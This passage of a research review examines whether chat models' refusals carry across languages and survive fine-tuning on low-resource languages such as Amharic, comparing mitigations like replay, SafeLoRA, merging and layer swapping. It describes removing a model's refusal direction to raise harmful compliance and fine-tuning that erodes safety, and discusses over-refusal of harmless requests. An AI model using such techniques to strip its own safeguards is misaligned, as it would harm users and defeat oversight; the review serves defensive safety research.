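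The route is also unlikely to fully explain the results after longer training. After training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the heavily safety-trained Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge exam fell from 63.1% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Guo, Chen and colleagues interpret this as ordinary catastrophic forgetting on top of the earlier damage. LoRA prevented most of the loss of knowledge, but it protected refusals less as training continued, with unsafe answers rising to 11.0% after 100 examples and 31.2% after 5,000.

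That matters for rare data, because teaching a model a language usually takes far more text than any of these experiments used. Cao and colleagues trained on 1,600 English examples and Guo, Chen and colleagues on at most 5,000, so a developer who continues pretraining on hundreds of millions of Amharic tokens can't assume that the distinction at the end of the request will survive. The developer could check by fitting the frozen probes to the original model, then applying them to the Amharic version and to a copy trained on an equal amount of English text. If the probe reading at the end of English requests fell only in the Amharic version, the Amharic text would have erased something that the English text had not. The original model may provide no usable baseline for requests in Amharic, because the probes may not be able to separate harmful from harmless ones even before the added training.

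## Is refusal shared across languages or tied to English

Safety training is mostly in English, so a chat model can refuse a harmful request in Amharic only if something it learned in English carries over. One view is that a model has a single refusal mechanism that works in every language it understands. The opposing view is that refusal is tied to English and barely works in some other languages.

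The two positions lead to different predictions when a developer teaches a model a low-resource language such as Amharic. If refusal is shared, the model should start refusing harmful Amharic requests once it understands them. Damage from the Amharic training data should also appear in English tests, and English safety examples should repair refusal in both languages. If refusal is tied to English, the model can learn to understand harmful Amharic requests without learning to refuse them. Its English test results might not change, and the developer would have to write safety examples in Amharic.

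### One refusal direction in fourteen languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, by Wang and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence for a shared mechanism. They calculated the refusal direction from English prompts alone, removed it from several models, and gave the models 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. Compliance rose substantially across the languages. Removing directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more in languages where the models had mostly refused. Adding a direction lowered compliance.

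The refusal directions were also roughly parallel across languages. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute the remaining failures to weaker recognition of harmful requests, because models separate them from harmless ones less clearly outside English. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B's separation score was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. But this score predicts behavior poorly. Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, yet Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

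The English refusal direction had less effect in Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the experiment. Adding the direction to Gemma-2-9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The team warns that its findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

Fine-tuning results also suggest that refusal is shared across languages. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, found that fine-tuning that damages safety in one language generally damages it in others. Bhardwaj and colleagues weakened refusals in Chinese and Vietnamese by training only on harmless English data.

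Safety repairs spread across languages less dependably. When Shen and colleagues gave a base model safety training only in English, its average rate of harmful responses in low-resource languages did not change. *LASA* (2026) reports more success with a method that attaches safety training to an intermediate layer, where the model groups requests by meaning instead of by language. Safety improved most in low-resource languages that were absent from the training data. This suggests that a repair can spread if it acts on a representation the languages share.

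### The English signal in four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested three chat models (7 to 8 billion parameters) in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using harmful prompts from Do-Not-Answer, a public set of questions that a model should decline.

Each question had two versions. For the literal version, native speakers corrected a machine translation. For the localized version, they rewrote the question the way people in the community would ask it. Some of these changes were small, such as replacing *bandia*, a Swahili word for "fake", with the more colloquial *feki*.

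For each language, the team took the usual difference between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, here at layer 16. If **e** is this difference in English and **a** is the difference in an African language, then

retained component = 100% × (**a** · **e**) / (**e** · **e**)

The retained component is 100% if the two differences, **a** and **e**, are identical, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if **a** points partly in the opposite direction to **e**. For literal Swahili prompts in Llama, **a** · **e** was 4.73 and **e** · **e** was 17.32, so the retained component was 4.73 / 17.32 = 27.3%.

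That number depends on both direction and length. The cosine between the Swahili and English differences was 0.46, and the Swahili difference was 0.59 times as long as the English one, which multiply to 0.27. If the two had been perfectly parallel, Swahili would still have scored only 59%. Across all twelve combinations of model and language, this ceiling ranges from 28% to 60%, so 100% is not a realistic standard.

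The table gives the retained component for literal and localized prompts, in percent.

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 / 4.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | −7.4 / −7.6 | 27.3 / 27.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 / 2.4 | −0.6 / −2.9 | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 / 6.6 | 1.0 / −2.2 | −1.2 / 0.5 | −1.1 / −2.3 |

The scores were low even with these ceilings. Eleven of the twelve combinations retained less than 10% of the English signal, and half of the literal scores were negative. Localizing the prompts never changed a score by more than about three points, so culturally specific wording is not the main reason for the loss. Oppong and colleagues conclude that these languages do not share a universal representation of harm with English.

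They also calculated how likely the models were to begin an answer with a standard refusal phrase, in English or in the language of the prompt. The average probability was about 1%. This fits their conclusion, but they give no English figure for comparison, and a model can refuse without using one of these phrases.

### Comprehension, token position and choice of prompts

Weak comprehension could explain much of the result. If a model can't read a Twi request, its activations can't reflect whether the request is harmful. Native speakers who read the answers judged Mistral weak in all four languages. Qwen2.5 answered one Twi question in French, guessing that it was in Wolof, and answered an Amharic one in Chinese.

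Oppong and colleagues argue that the models' comprehension was sometimes good enough. In their main example, Mistral agreed in Swahili to find a buyer for stolen goods, and they say it clearly understood the request. But the note attached to that example describes the model's understanding of the prompt as limited. Llama's Swahili answers were better, and the reviewers noted that they showed both comprehension and caution. Llama with Swahili was also the only combination with a substantial retained component.

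Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters often have trouble understanding lower-resource languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that four models of this size correctly recovered 99.2% of goals in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% in lower-resource languages.

The token position where activations are read also matters, since Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the whole prompt. Oppong and colleagues say only that they read the final input token, so their score could measure either property. They also used layer 16 throughout and did not test whether adding or removing their English direction changes refusals. Wang and colleagues chose the token and layer for each direction by its effect on refusals, and in Llama the directions for different languages were most similar around layer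 12.

The choice of harmless prompts is a more serious problem. The English ones came from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a collection of translated sentences, and the rest from versions of the Aya instruction dataset. Each difference therefore reflects a change of dataset as well as the change from harmless to harmful, which could lower the similarity between English and the African languages. The team also subtracted the same harmless average when computing the literal and localized differences, which could explain why the two are almost identical, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.996.

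Another problem is that a direction calculated from harmful requests the model readily answers will capture little about refusal, whatever mechanism the model uses when it does refuse. Wang and colleagues avoided this by discarding harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. Oppong and colleagues do not describe doing so.

A control in a better-resourced language would help show how much these problems matter. Oppong and colleagues write that no suitable control language exists for models of this size, but Wang and colleagues obtained working directions from German and Thai in the same versions of Llama and Qwen. If German also scored below 10% with the newer method, the low scores for African languages would probably reflect the method more than the languages.

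### The same languages with matched prompts

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* comes close to such a check. Aziz, Hanif and Koto translated one set of harmful and harmless requests into 23 languages, including Swahili and Amharic, and tested the same Llama and Qwen models, plus Gemma-2-9B. They calculated one direction from ten high-resource languages and scored every request by how far its activation lay along that direction.

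In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and even the weakest results were far above the 50% expected from guessing. The models nevertheless refused far less often in the low-resource languages:

| Language | Harmful requests refused, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful requests refused, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 92.7% | 89.5% |
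| Swahili | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Amharic | 9.8% | 4.4% |

A weak signal can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones well. Suppose harmful requests score 10 points above harmless ones on average in English but only 1 point above in Amharic, so the retained component is 10%. If the Amharic scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5, a random harmful request will still outscore a random harmless one about 92% of the time. But the Amharic scores may still be too low to trigger a refusal. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, and that refusals in these languages peaked only after a larger push along the direction.

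This can explain how the retained component could be small and positive despite good separation, but not how it could be negative. For Amharic in Llama, the mismatched prompts or the different layer is a more likely explanation. For Llama, Aziz and colleagues used layer 10, where removing the direction reduced refusals most.

Part of the separation in their results may reflect style, as with Cao and colleagues' probes, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. A readable signal also doesn't always lead to a refusal. The team trained a classifier to flag harmful requests and added the direction whenever it did. In Amharic, Qwen's classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful requests, but Qwen did not refuse many of the flagged requests even with the direction added. These non-refusals made up 52.1% of all harmful Amharic requests. The judge counted garbled answers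 as non-refusals, so poor Amharic may account for some of them.

The low retained components are weak evidence that refusal is tied to English, because poor comprehension and the measurement method could explain many of them. Matched prompts also reveal a usable signal in two of the same languages. A large gap remains, however, between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it.

### English tokens in the later layers

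Upadhayay and Behzadan looked for a tie to English inside Llama 3 models they had fine-tuned on Newari and on Reverse Newari, an invented language in which each Newari word is spelled backwards. They used two models for each language, one of them also trained on translation exercises to and from English.

They asked each model 51 harmful questions in its new language. They then applied the logit lens to the first 100 tokens of each answer to measure the average probability that each of the 32 layers gave to English and to the new language. The new language gained probability only from about layer 25 onward. In all four models, safe answers kept more probability on English in those layers than unsafe answers did.

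Upadhayay and Behzadan conclude that English acts as an anchor for safety and that a late switch to the new language bypasses it. But their evidence is a correlation between two properties of the same answers. If the model learned its refusals in English, the decision to refuse might come first and keep the English probability high. Safe and unsafe answers also contain different words, and a model may have closer English equivalents for some of them. To test whether English probability affects refusal, they would have had to raise or lower it during an answer and see whether the refusal rate changed.

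The translation exercises make the anchor explanation harder to accept. They raised the English probability in both safe and unsafe answers, yet the number of unsafe answers rose from 36 to 47 out of 51 in Newari and from 14 to 16 in Reverse Newari. If English protected the model, unsafe answers should have become rarer. The Newari increase is too large to attribute to the choice of questions alone, although each count comes from a single trained model.

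English probability was therefore higher in each model's safer answers, but it was also higher in the less safe model of each pair. Better comprehension could explain both patterns. Translation exercises may teach a model to connect Newari words with English ones, which would raise the English probability and help the model understand a harmful question well enough to answer. Within a single model, refusals could still have a higher English probability than other answers.

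The results also depend heavily on the questions. On these 51, the model trained only on Newari gave far more unsafe answers than the one trained only on Reverse Newari (71% against 27%). On the 100 requests from JailbreakBench, the order was reversed (44% for Newari and 65% for Reverse Newari). A layer analysis based on only one of these sets may not describe how the models refuse in general.

### Languages that a model knows to different degrees

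In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the Wang experiment on Qwen2.5-14B in three languages the original left out. Belarusian is at level 3 on the 0-to-5 resource scale, while Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, are at level 1. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with after she removed a direction calculated from each language.

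| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Tajik requests | Bashkir requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 92.0 | 87.9 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 97.7 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 89.5 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 92.0 | 88.6 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 84.6 | 72.2 |

The model behaved much the same in Belarusian as in English. In Tajik and Bashkir, it already complied with about nine in ten requests, so removing the refusal direction could raise compliance only slightly. Adding the English direction was a more informative test. It reduced compliance from 92% to 43% in Tajik and from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, so the English mechanism can produce refusals even in languages where the model rarely refuses on its own.

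Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree, and that directions from Tajik and Bashkir do not reliably affect refusals in any language. The second conclusion is too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian, so it evidently contains part of the shared direction.

Ivanova's measurements are also relevant to the African results because they show that a measurement at one layer can miss a signal that appears at another. At layer 30, where she extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it (cosine about −0.01). By Oppong and colleagues' measure, Bashkir would have retained almost nothing of the English signal, yet adding the English direction more than halved compliance in Bashkir. Similarity to English peaked around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and around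 layers 20 to 25 for Tajik. These results come from one model, and Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of any of the three languages, was least confident in her check of the Bashkir translations.

A language can also share one stage of refusal with English but not another. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and the major Indian languages. In the middle layers, its directions for harmful requests in Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam had cosine similarities of about 0.9 with the English direction. The change that produced a refusal came in later layers and was nearly orthogonal to those directions.

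Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Kompella and Mahajan identified the ten experts whose use was most closely associated with harmful requests in each language. Each Indian language shared five to seven of these with English at layer 11, but at most two in the last layer. They suggest this divergence may cause uneven refusals, though they did not test this by changing which experts the model uses.

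The researchers tested the shared signal on harmful requests in Indian languages that the model had answered. Adding the harmfulness direction at layer 10 for every token the model generated turned 65% of those answers into refusals, while the same change made it refuse only 4% of harmless requests. The model could evidently refuse in these languages when the signal was strong enough. However, it wrote most of its reasoning in English even when the request was in an Indian language, so part of what looks shared across languages may come from reasoning in English.

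The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Languages that a model handles well share much of its refusal mechanism, and the English direction still has some influence in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. In a language the model handles very poorly, harmful requests produce a weak signal or one in different layers, and refusals are rare. Oppong and colleagues are right that English safety training doesn't protect speakers of such a language, but their measurements don't show that the mechanism would remain inaccessible if the model were better at the language. Familiarity doesn't explain everything either, because Sarvam-30B detected harm in Indian languages much as it did in English and still answered some of the harmful requests.

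A developer who continues pretraining a model in Amharic probably risks a period when the model understands harmful requests well enough to answer them but not well enough to refuse them reliably. A fine-tuning experiment by Upadhayay and Behzadan roughly illustrates this risk. They trained GPT-4o mini on 4,000 harmless examples to answer only in a language that was new to it. It then gave unsafe answers to 7 of 100 harmful requests in English and 31 of 100 in the new language. Most of its answers in the new language were still safe, so either some refusals had carried over or the model often failed to give usable help.

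None of these studies tracked refusals in a single safety-trained model while it learned a natural language from large amounts of text. A developer could do this by testing the model at regular intervals during Amharic pretraining, measuring its comprehension, how often it refuses requests it understands, and the effect of adding the English refusal direction. If refusals rise along with comprehension, Amharic is connecting to the shared refusal mechanism. If comprehension improves but refusals stay rare unless the English direction is added, the mechanism can produce refusals in Amharic, but Amharic requests are not triggering it.

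## Training so that refusals survive

A developer who fine-tunes a chat model on Amharic can train more gently, mix in safety examples, restrict which weights change, or repair the model afterwards. Researchers have tested most of these measures only in English, and few have checked whether a protected model starts refusing harmless requests too.

### How strongly to train

The learning rate has the clearest effect on refusals of any training setting. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a higher learning rate with smaller batches nearly tripled the damage from the same Alpaca data. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B on English data made it comply with more harmful requests, and Hawkins and colleagues' gentler setting removed more than half of that increase. Warming up the learning rate gradually has almost no downside and sometimes prevents most of the damage.

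LoRA seems to protect refusals better than full fine-tuning, but not reliably. Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on instruction-style data, then measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Llama complied 34% to 59% of the time with LoRA and 54% to 84% with full fine-tuning. Qwen complied 23% to 34% of the time with LoRA and 41% to 71% with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning used a tenth of LoRA's learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training more weights.

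A model can also learn less of a new language with LoRA than with full training. The *BYOL* project continued pretraining a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model on Chichewa. The model's average score on a set of Chichewa tests rose from 40.0 to 51.8 with full training, but only to 43.6 with LoRA at rank 64 and 49.6 at rank 512.

The number of passes through the data is harder to use as a safeguard. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four chat models on five English datasets for five passes, with two LoRA ranks and two choices of layers. Averaged over those settings, the share of answers that Llama Guard flagged as harmful generally rose during the first two passes and fell later. In both 8-billion-parameter models, it ended close to where it had started. Accuracy on the new task was usually highest after the last pass, so stopping early could produce a less accurate and less safe model.

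That recovery may not mean that refusals return. When the team trained Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca, the share of harmful answers fell between the first and fifth passes, but compliance with harmful requests rose. Some models trained on one-word answers also became incoherent. The team kept the learning rate fixed, so the pattern may not hold at other rates.

### Mixing in safety examples

Adding refusals to the training data directly trains the model to keep refusing. *Unforgotten Safety* cites earlier work in which safety examples amounting to up to 5% of the new data were enough, while larger shares could make a model refuse harmless requests. A smaller share may also be enough. In one of the paper's own tests, which used a replay method on 5,000 examples, reducing the safety examples from 250 to 50 raised the rate of harmful answers only from 2.3% to 3.5%, compared with 76.7% under ordinary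 training. This test was harsher than benign fine-tuning because a tenth of the training examples were harmful.

A fixed percentage is less useful for continued pretraining. Five percent of 200 million tokens is 10 million, or about 50,000 safety examples of 200 tokens each. Few low-resource languages have that many. Starting with a few hundred examples and adding more if the refusal rate falls during training would make more sense.

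Safety examples also need harmless requests alongside them, or the model may learn to refuse those too. Lim and colleagues showed this in Singlish. They took a model they had already taught to refuse and trained it further with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from individual answers labeled good or bad. When the KTO data included both toxic and safe prompts, the model refused 99.6% of toxic prompts and 1.0% of safe ones. With only toxic prompts, the figures were 99.3% and 30.6%. They also tried direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They had such pairs only for toxic prompts, and this method on its own produced a model that refused 69.4% of safe prompts.

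English safety examples can help in other languages, but only some of the time. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on 70,000 to 80,000 instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu, and repeated the training with 2,000 English safety examples mixed in. According to Qwen3Guard, the more accurate of their two judges, Llama-3.1-8B's average share of unsafe answers was 32.6% before training, 37.8% after language training alone and 26.0% after training with the safety examples. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 22.2%, 32.3% and 25.8%, respectively.

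Most of the damage from language training occurred in Korean, the best-resourced of the four languages. The unsafe share rose by 19 points in Llama and 29 in Qwen, compared with at most 8 in any other language. The rarity hypothesis predicts the opposite. But the Korean data included Korean versions of Alpaca and Dolly, which weaken refusals in English too, and the experiment had no English control.

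The English examples did not help in Swahili, the language Qwen understood least. A copy of Qwen trained only on English safety data gave slightly more unsafe answers in Swahili than the original did (31.4% compared with 27.2%). In a separate study that used the same model and test, a judge classified 87% of the original model's Swahili answers as invalid. Shen and colleagues' results in Kamba suggest that safety examples written in a poorly understood language may not help either until the model understands that language better.

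### Copying refusals from a stronger model

A developer who lacks safety examples in a language might ask a stronger model to write them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 safety-related prompts in ten languages, including Bengali and Hindi, and used LoRA to train three smaller models to imitate its answers. They then tested the models on harmful requests from Deng and colleagues' work, in high-, medium- and low-resource languages.

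All three models gave more unsafe answers on average, although the increase in Llama was not statistically significant. Gemma-2-2B was the worst affected, with its rate of unsafe answers rising by 16.6 points overall and by 18.1 points in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Runs with other seeds gave similar results for Gemma. Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate still did not improve safety, and full fine-tuning of Gemma was almost as damaging as LoRA.

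The team partly blamed the teacher's more nuanced answers, such as careful discussions of controversial history or responses to unsafe role-play. A judge model labeled 33.1% of the answers as these "boundary" cases and 57.2% as simple refusals. The team then trained new copies on the simple refusals alone. The table gives the share of unsafe answers and the accuracy on school arithmetic.

| Model | Unsafe before | After all teacher answers | After simple refusals only | Arithmetic before | Arithmetic after simple refusals only |
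|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.7% |

Filtering made Llama and Qwen safer than they were before training, but Gemma was still less safe. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* repeats the 16.6-point figure but also says that the method improved resistance in both high- and low-resource languages. This claim is too favorable, because without filtering all three models got worse on average.

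The filtered dataset was also much smaller, so part of the benefit could have come from less training. Training on a random subset of the same size would have tested this. Zhang and colleagues did not report how the models handled harmless requests, and Lim and colleagues' results suggest that training on thousands of simple refusals could make a model refuse many of them. A developer who copies refusals should therefore filter them, add answered harmless requests and test for over-refusal.

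### Replay and penalties on weight change

Continual learning is the study of how to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. *Unforgotten Safety* applies several of these methods to preserving refusals. The team safety-trained base models on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts, then fine-tuned them on arithmetic, movie-review sentiment or Python code.

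Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

loss = task loss + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

Here θᵢ,safe is the value of weight i after safety training, Fᵢ estimates how much that weight matters for refusals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two weights each move by 0.01 and λ is 1. If F is 1,000 for one weight and 1 for the other, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.00005, so training mostly avoids changing the important weight.

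Dark experience replay (DER) keeps a small set of safety examples and the scores, or logits, that the safety-trained model gave to each possible next token. Each training step then involves these stages:

1. Compute the usual loss on a batch of new examples.
2. Run the current model on some of the stored safety examples.
3. Square the differences between its logits and the stored ones, multiply by λ, and add the result to the loss.
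4. Update the weights to reduce the total.

If the stored logit for the first word of a refusal was 14 and the current model gives 11, that word adds 9λ to the loss. DER therefore counteracts a weakening tendency to refuse before the model's visible answers change.

Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) also stores safety examples but uses them to change the direction of an update. It compares the gradient of the new task, g, with the gradient on the safety examples, s. If g · s is negative, the update would make refusals less likely, so the method replaces g with

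g − (g · s / s · s) s

For example, if g = (3, −1) and s = (0, 1), the new gradient is (3, 0). The update still reduces the loss on the new task but no longer raises the safety loss, at least for a small enough step.

Learning without forgetting (LwF) needs no stored safety data. It penalizes changes in the model's last hidden states (the activations just before its output) on the new task's examples.

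The table shows results for Llama-2-7B after benign fine-tuning. The middle columns give the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over three English test sets.

| Method | Unsafe after arithmetic | Unsafe after sentiment | Unsafe after code | Arithmetic score | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
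| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6% | 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% | 18.9% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% | 8.5% |

DER and A-GEM prevented nearly all of the damage with little loss in the new skill. DER's 2.8-point drop in arithmetic is within sampling error for a 500-question test. The weight penalty did worst. It failed to protect refusals during arithmetic training and more than halved the code score.

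Much of DER's benefit probably comes from the safety examples themselves. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, ordinary training led to unsafe answers 77% to 87% of the time. Mixing in safety examples alone reduced that to between 5.8% and 7.2%, and DER reduced it to between 1.7% and 5.9%. But DER's models refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with about 1% after ordinary training and at most 3% with LwF. The paper gives no such figures for the benign runs.

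These experiments were all in English. In a model that rarely refuses in Amharic, stored logits for Amharic requests would preserve weak refusals, so English logits would be a better starting point. LwF might also interfere with learning Amharic, because it would keep the model close to the representations it had before it understood the language.

Yamaguchi and colleagues restricted weight changes while training on five low-resource languages, but they too tested safety only in English. Their method scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, measured on 500 samples from the original model's instruction data. It then adds up the scores in each column of a weight matrix and freezes the higher-scoring half of the columns. Most of the safety benefit came simply from changing fewer weights, but the method also protected other skills. The 7B model's chat and instruction-following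 scores fell by an average of 5.9%, compared with 34.1% for full training, and it learned the new languages about as well as it did with full training.

### Repairing the model after training

Other methods leave the training unchanged and edit the weights afterwards. SafeLoRA subtracts a model's base weights from its chat weights to find the directions in which chat and safety training moved the weights. In each layer, it replaces the LoRA update with its projection onto those directions if the two differ too much. This requires no data, but the developer must have the base model.

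Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that SafeLoRA's benefit depends on the model and task. They compared the most accurate SafeLoRA version with the most accurate ordinary one for 16 combinations of model and dataset. The share of harmful answers was lower with SafeLoRA in 11 combinations and higher in 5. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on arithmetic, the harmful share fell from 6.9% to 3.2% with SafeLoRA, and accuracy dropped by less than a point. For Qwen3-8B trained on science questions, the harmful share rose from 5.7% to 9.7%, and accuracy fell by about two points.

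The benefit of such methods is also easy to overstate. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a related method, SaLoRA, raised the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama from 82% to 99% during benign fine-tuning. Ordinary LoRA raised it to 95%, so only four of the 17 points came from the protective method.

Model merging adds back part of what the original chat model learned. The *BYOL* team trained a language expert, E, from a base model, B, and combined it with the original chat model, C:

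merged model = B + α(C − B) + β(E − B)

Suppose that one weight is 1.00 in the base model, 1.20 in the chat model and 1.10 in the expert. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.6, the values the team chose for Chichewa, the merged weight is

1.00 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 1.14

If α and β are both 1, the result is 1.30, the same as adding a full chat vector. A larger β favors the new language, and a larger α favors the original model's behavior. In *BYOL*'s tests, raising β and lowering α by the same amount improved Chichewa scores until β reached 0.7, but English scores declined gradually once β passed 0.3.

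Merging also restored most of the scores on English toxicity tests. On ToxiGen, where higher is better, the original 4-billion-parameter chat model scored 81.5, the unmerged Chichewa expert 42.5 and the merged model 77.6. On a test of social bias, the merged model recovered about half of the expert's loss. None of these tests measures refusals, and the team writes that merging alone is unlikely to guarantee safety in many languages.

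Yamaguchi and colleagues are more pessimistic and write that repairs after training largely fail to restore a chat model's core abilities. Their conclusion may differ because they study models adapted only on plain text in the new language, whereas *BYOL* included English text and instruction tuning in its expert's training.

### Moving safety-relevant layers

Shin and Hwang combined a language model with an English safety model, both fine-tuned from the same chat model. For each layer, they measured how much each kind of training had changed the weights relative to their original size. They then divided by the total over all layers, which gives two shares, p_safe and p_lang, and compared them:

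d = p_safe − p_lang

The new model takes a layer from the safety model if d is above 0.001 and from the language model if d is below −0.001. Otherwise it uses the average of the two. For example, a layer that accounts for 3.5% of the safety model's change and 3.0% of the language model's has d = 0.005, so it comes from the safety model. In Llama trained on Korean, the safety model had changed most in the middle layers and the language model in the outer ones. The pattern was less clear in Bengali and Swahili.

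The table gives the share of answers that Qwen3Guard classified as unsafe. It compares this method with mixing in safety examples and with task arithmetic, which adds together the weight changes of the safety and language models.

| Model and language | Original | Language training only | Safety examples mixed in | Changes added | Layers moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Korean | 36.1% | 54.8% | 35.9% | 20.6% | 11.8% |
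| Llama, Bengali | 36.6% | 36.9% | 22.2% | 26.4% | 24.8% |
| Llama, Swahili | 14.7% | 17.8% | 12.7% | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| Llama, Telugu | 42.8% | 41.8% | 33.3% | 31.8% | 24.5% |
| Qwen, Korean | 11.0% | 40.1% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 6.8% |
| Qwen, Bengali | 17.0% | 20.1% | 23.2% | 19.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen, Swahili | 27.2% | 27.9% | 29.2% | 31.8% | 29.9% |
| Qwen, Telugu | 33.5% | 41.2% | 38.7% | 36.2% | 33.7% |

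Moving layers worked best on average, mainly because of its results in Korean. In Bengali and Swahili, mixing was slightly better for Llama, and no method helped Qwen in Swahili. Moving layers left average scores for knowledge, reading and arithmetic about the same or higher. But Shin and Hwang did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so some of the improvement in safety could come from the models refusing more requests of all kinds.

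### Which methods have been tried outside English

Few studies have both trained a model on a low-resource language and tested its refusals in that language.

| Method | Language of the new training data | Language of the safety test |
|---|---|---|
| More passes and SafeLoRA (Vishnubhotla and colleagues) | English | English |
| Toxic and safe prompts in the local language (Lim and colleagues) | Singlish | Singlish, plus one English toxicity test |
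| Copied refusals (Zhang and colleagues) | Ten languages, including Bengali | Ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese |
| Replay and weight penalties (*Unforgotten Safety*) | English | English |
| Frozen columns (Yamaguchi and colleagues) | Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa, Igbo | English |
| Merging (*BYOL*) | Chichewa, Māori | English, for bias and toxicity only |
| English safety examples and moved layers (Shin and Hwang) | Korean, Bengali, Swahili, Telugu | The same four languages |

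SafeAnchor and RefusalGuard (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri) have also been tested only in English. For a developer working on Amharic, the best-supported plan is to train as gently as the language allows and mix in a modest number of safety examples, along with harmless requests. Replay is a reasonable addition, though using it in Amharic would be an extrapolation. Merging and layer transfer require few resources, so the developer could try them afterwards on a copy of the model.

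### Testing again before release

Developers should test the final model again even if every earlier version passed, because each repair changes its behavior. The test should cover English, the new language and any other language people will use with the model, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals even in languages absent from the training data. For a specialist model, the test should also include requests from its field, which can draw harmful answers when general requests do not. In every language, the test should include harmless requests that look harmful. If the training text has a distinctive voice, as old newspapers and scripture do, developers should also ask the model open-ended questions about values.

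None of these studies proposes a threshold for release. Cao and colleagues use their ten-point cutoff only to sort models into two groups for analysis. A model can fall below that cutoff and still be unsafe, since it may help with nine more harmful requests in every hundred. A developer has to choose an acceptable increase before seeing the results, and that increase should be smaller for requests that could lead to serious injury.

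A small test can miss real damage, so a model shouldn't pass just because the test finds no significant difference. A better rule is to release the model only if the data rule out an increase in harmful compliance larger than a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is five points, harmful compliance rises by two, and the original and final models disagree on 10% of the requests. With 440 requests, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 4.5 points, so the model passes. With 100 requests, it is about 7.2 points, so the developer needs more data.

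This calculation applies to only one set of weights. A new training run needs its own test, since another seed can give a quite different result. The developer should also hold back some requests for a final test, because using one test both to choose the best of ten versions and to measure its safety makes that version look safer than it is.

A rule that compares a model before and after training doesn't work for a language the original model barely understood. Instead, the developer can limit the share of relevant answers that are harmful, and compare that share with the same model's share in English. Upadhayay and Behzadan's version of GPT-4o mini gave unsafe answers more than four times as often in its new language as in English. A developer should not release a model in the new language with a gap that large, however the model behaved before training.

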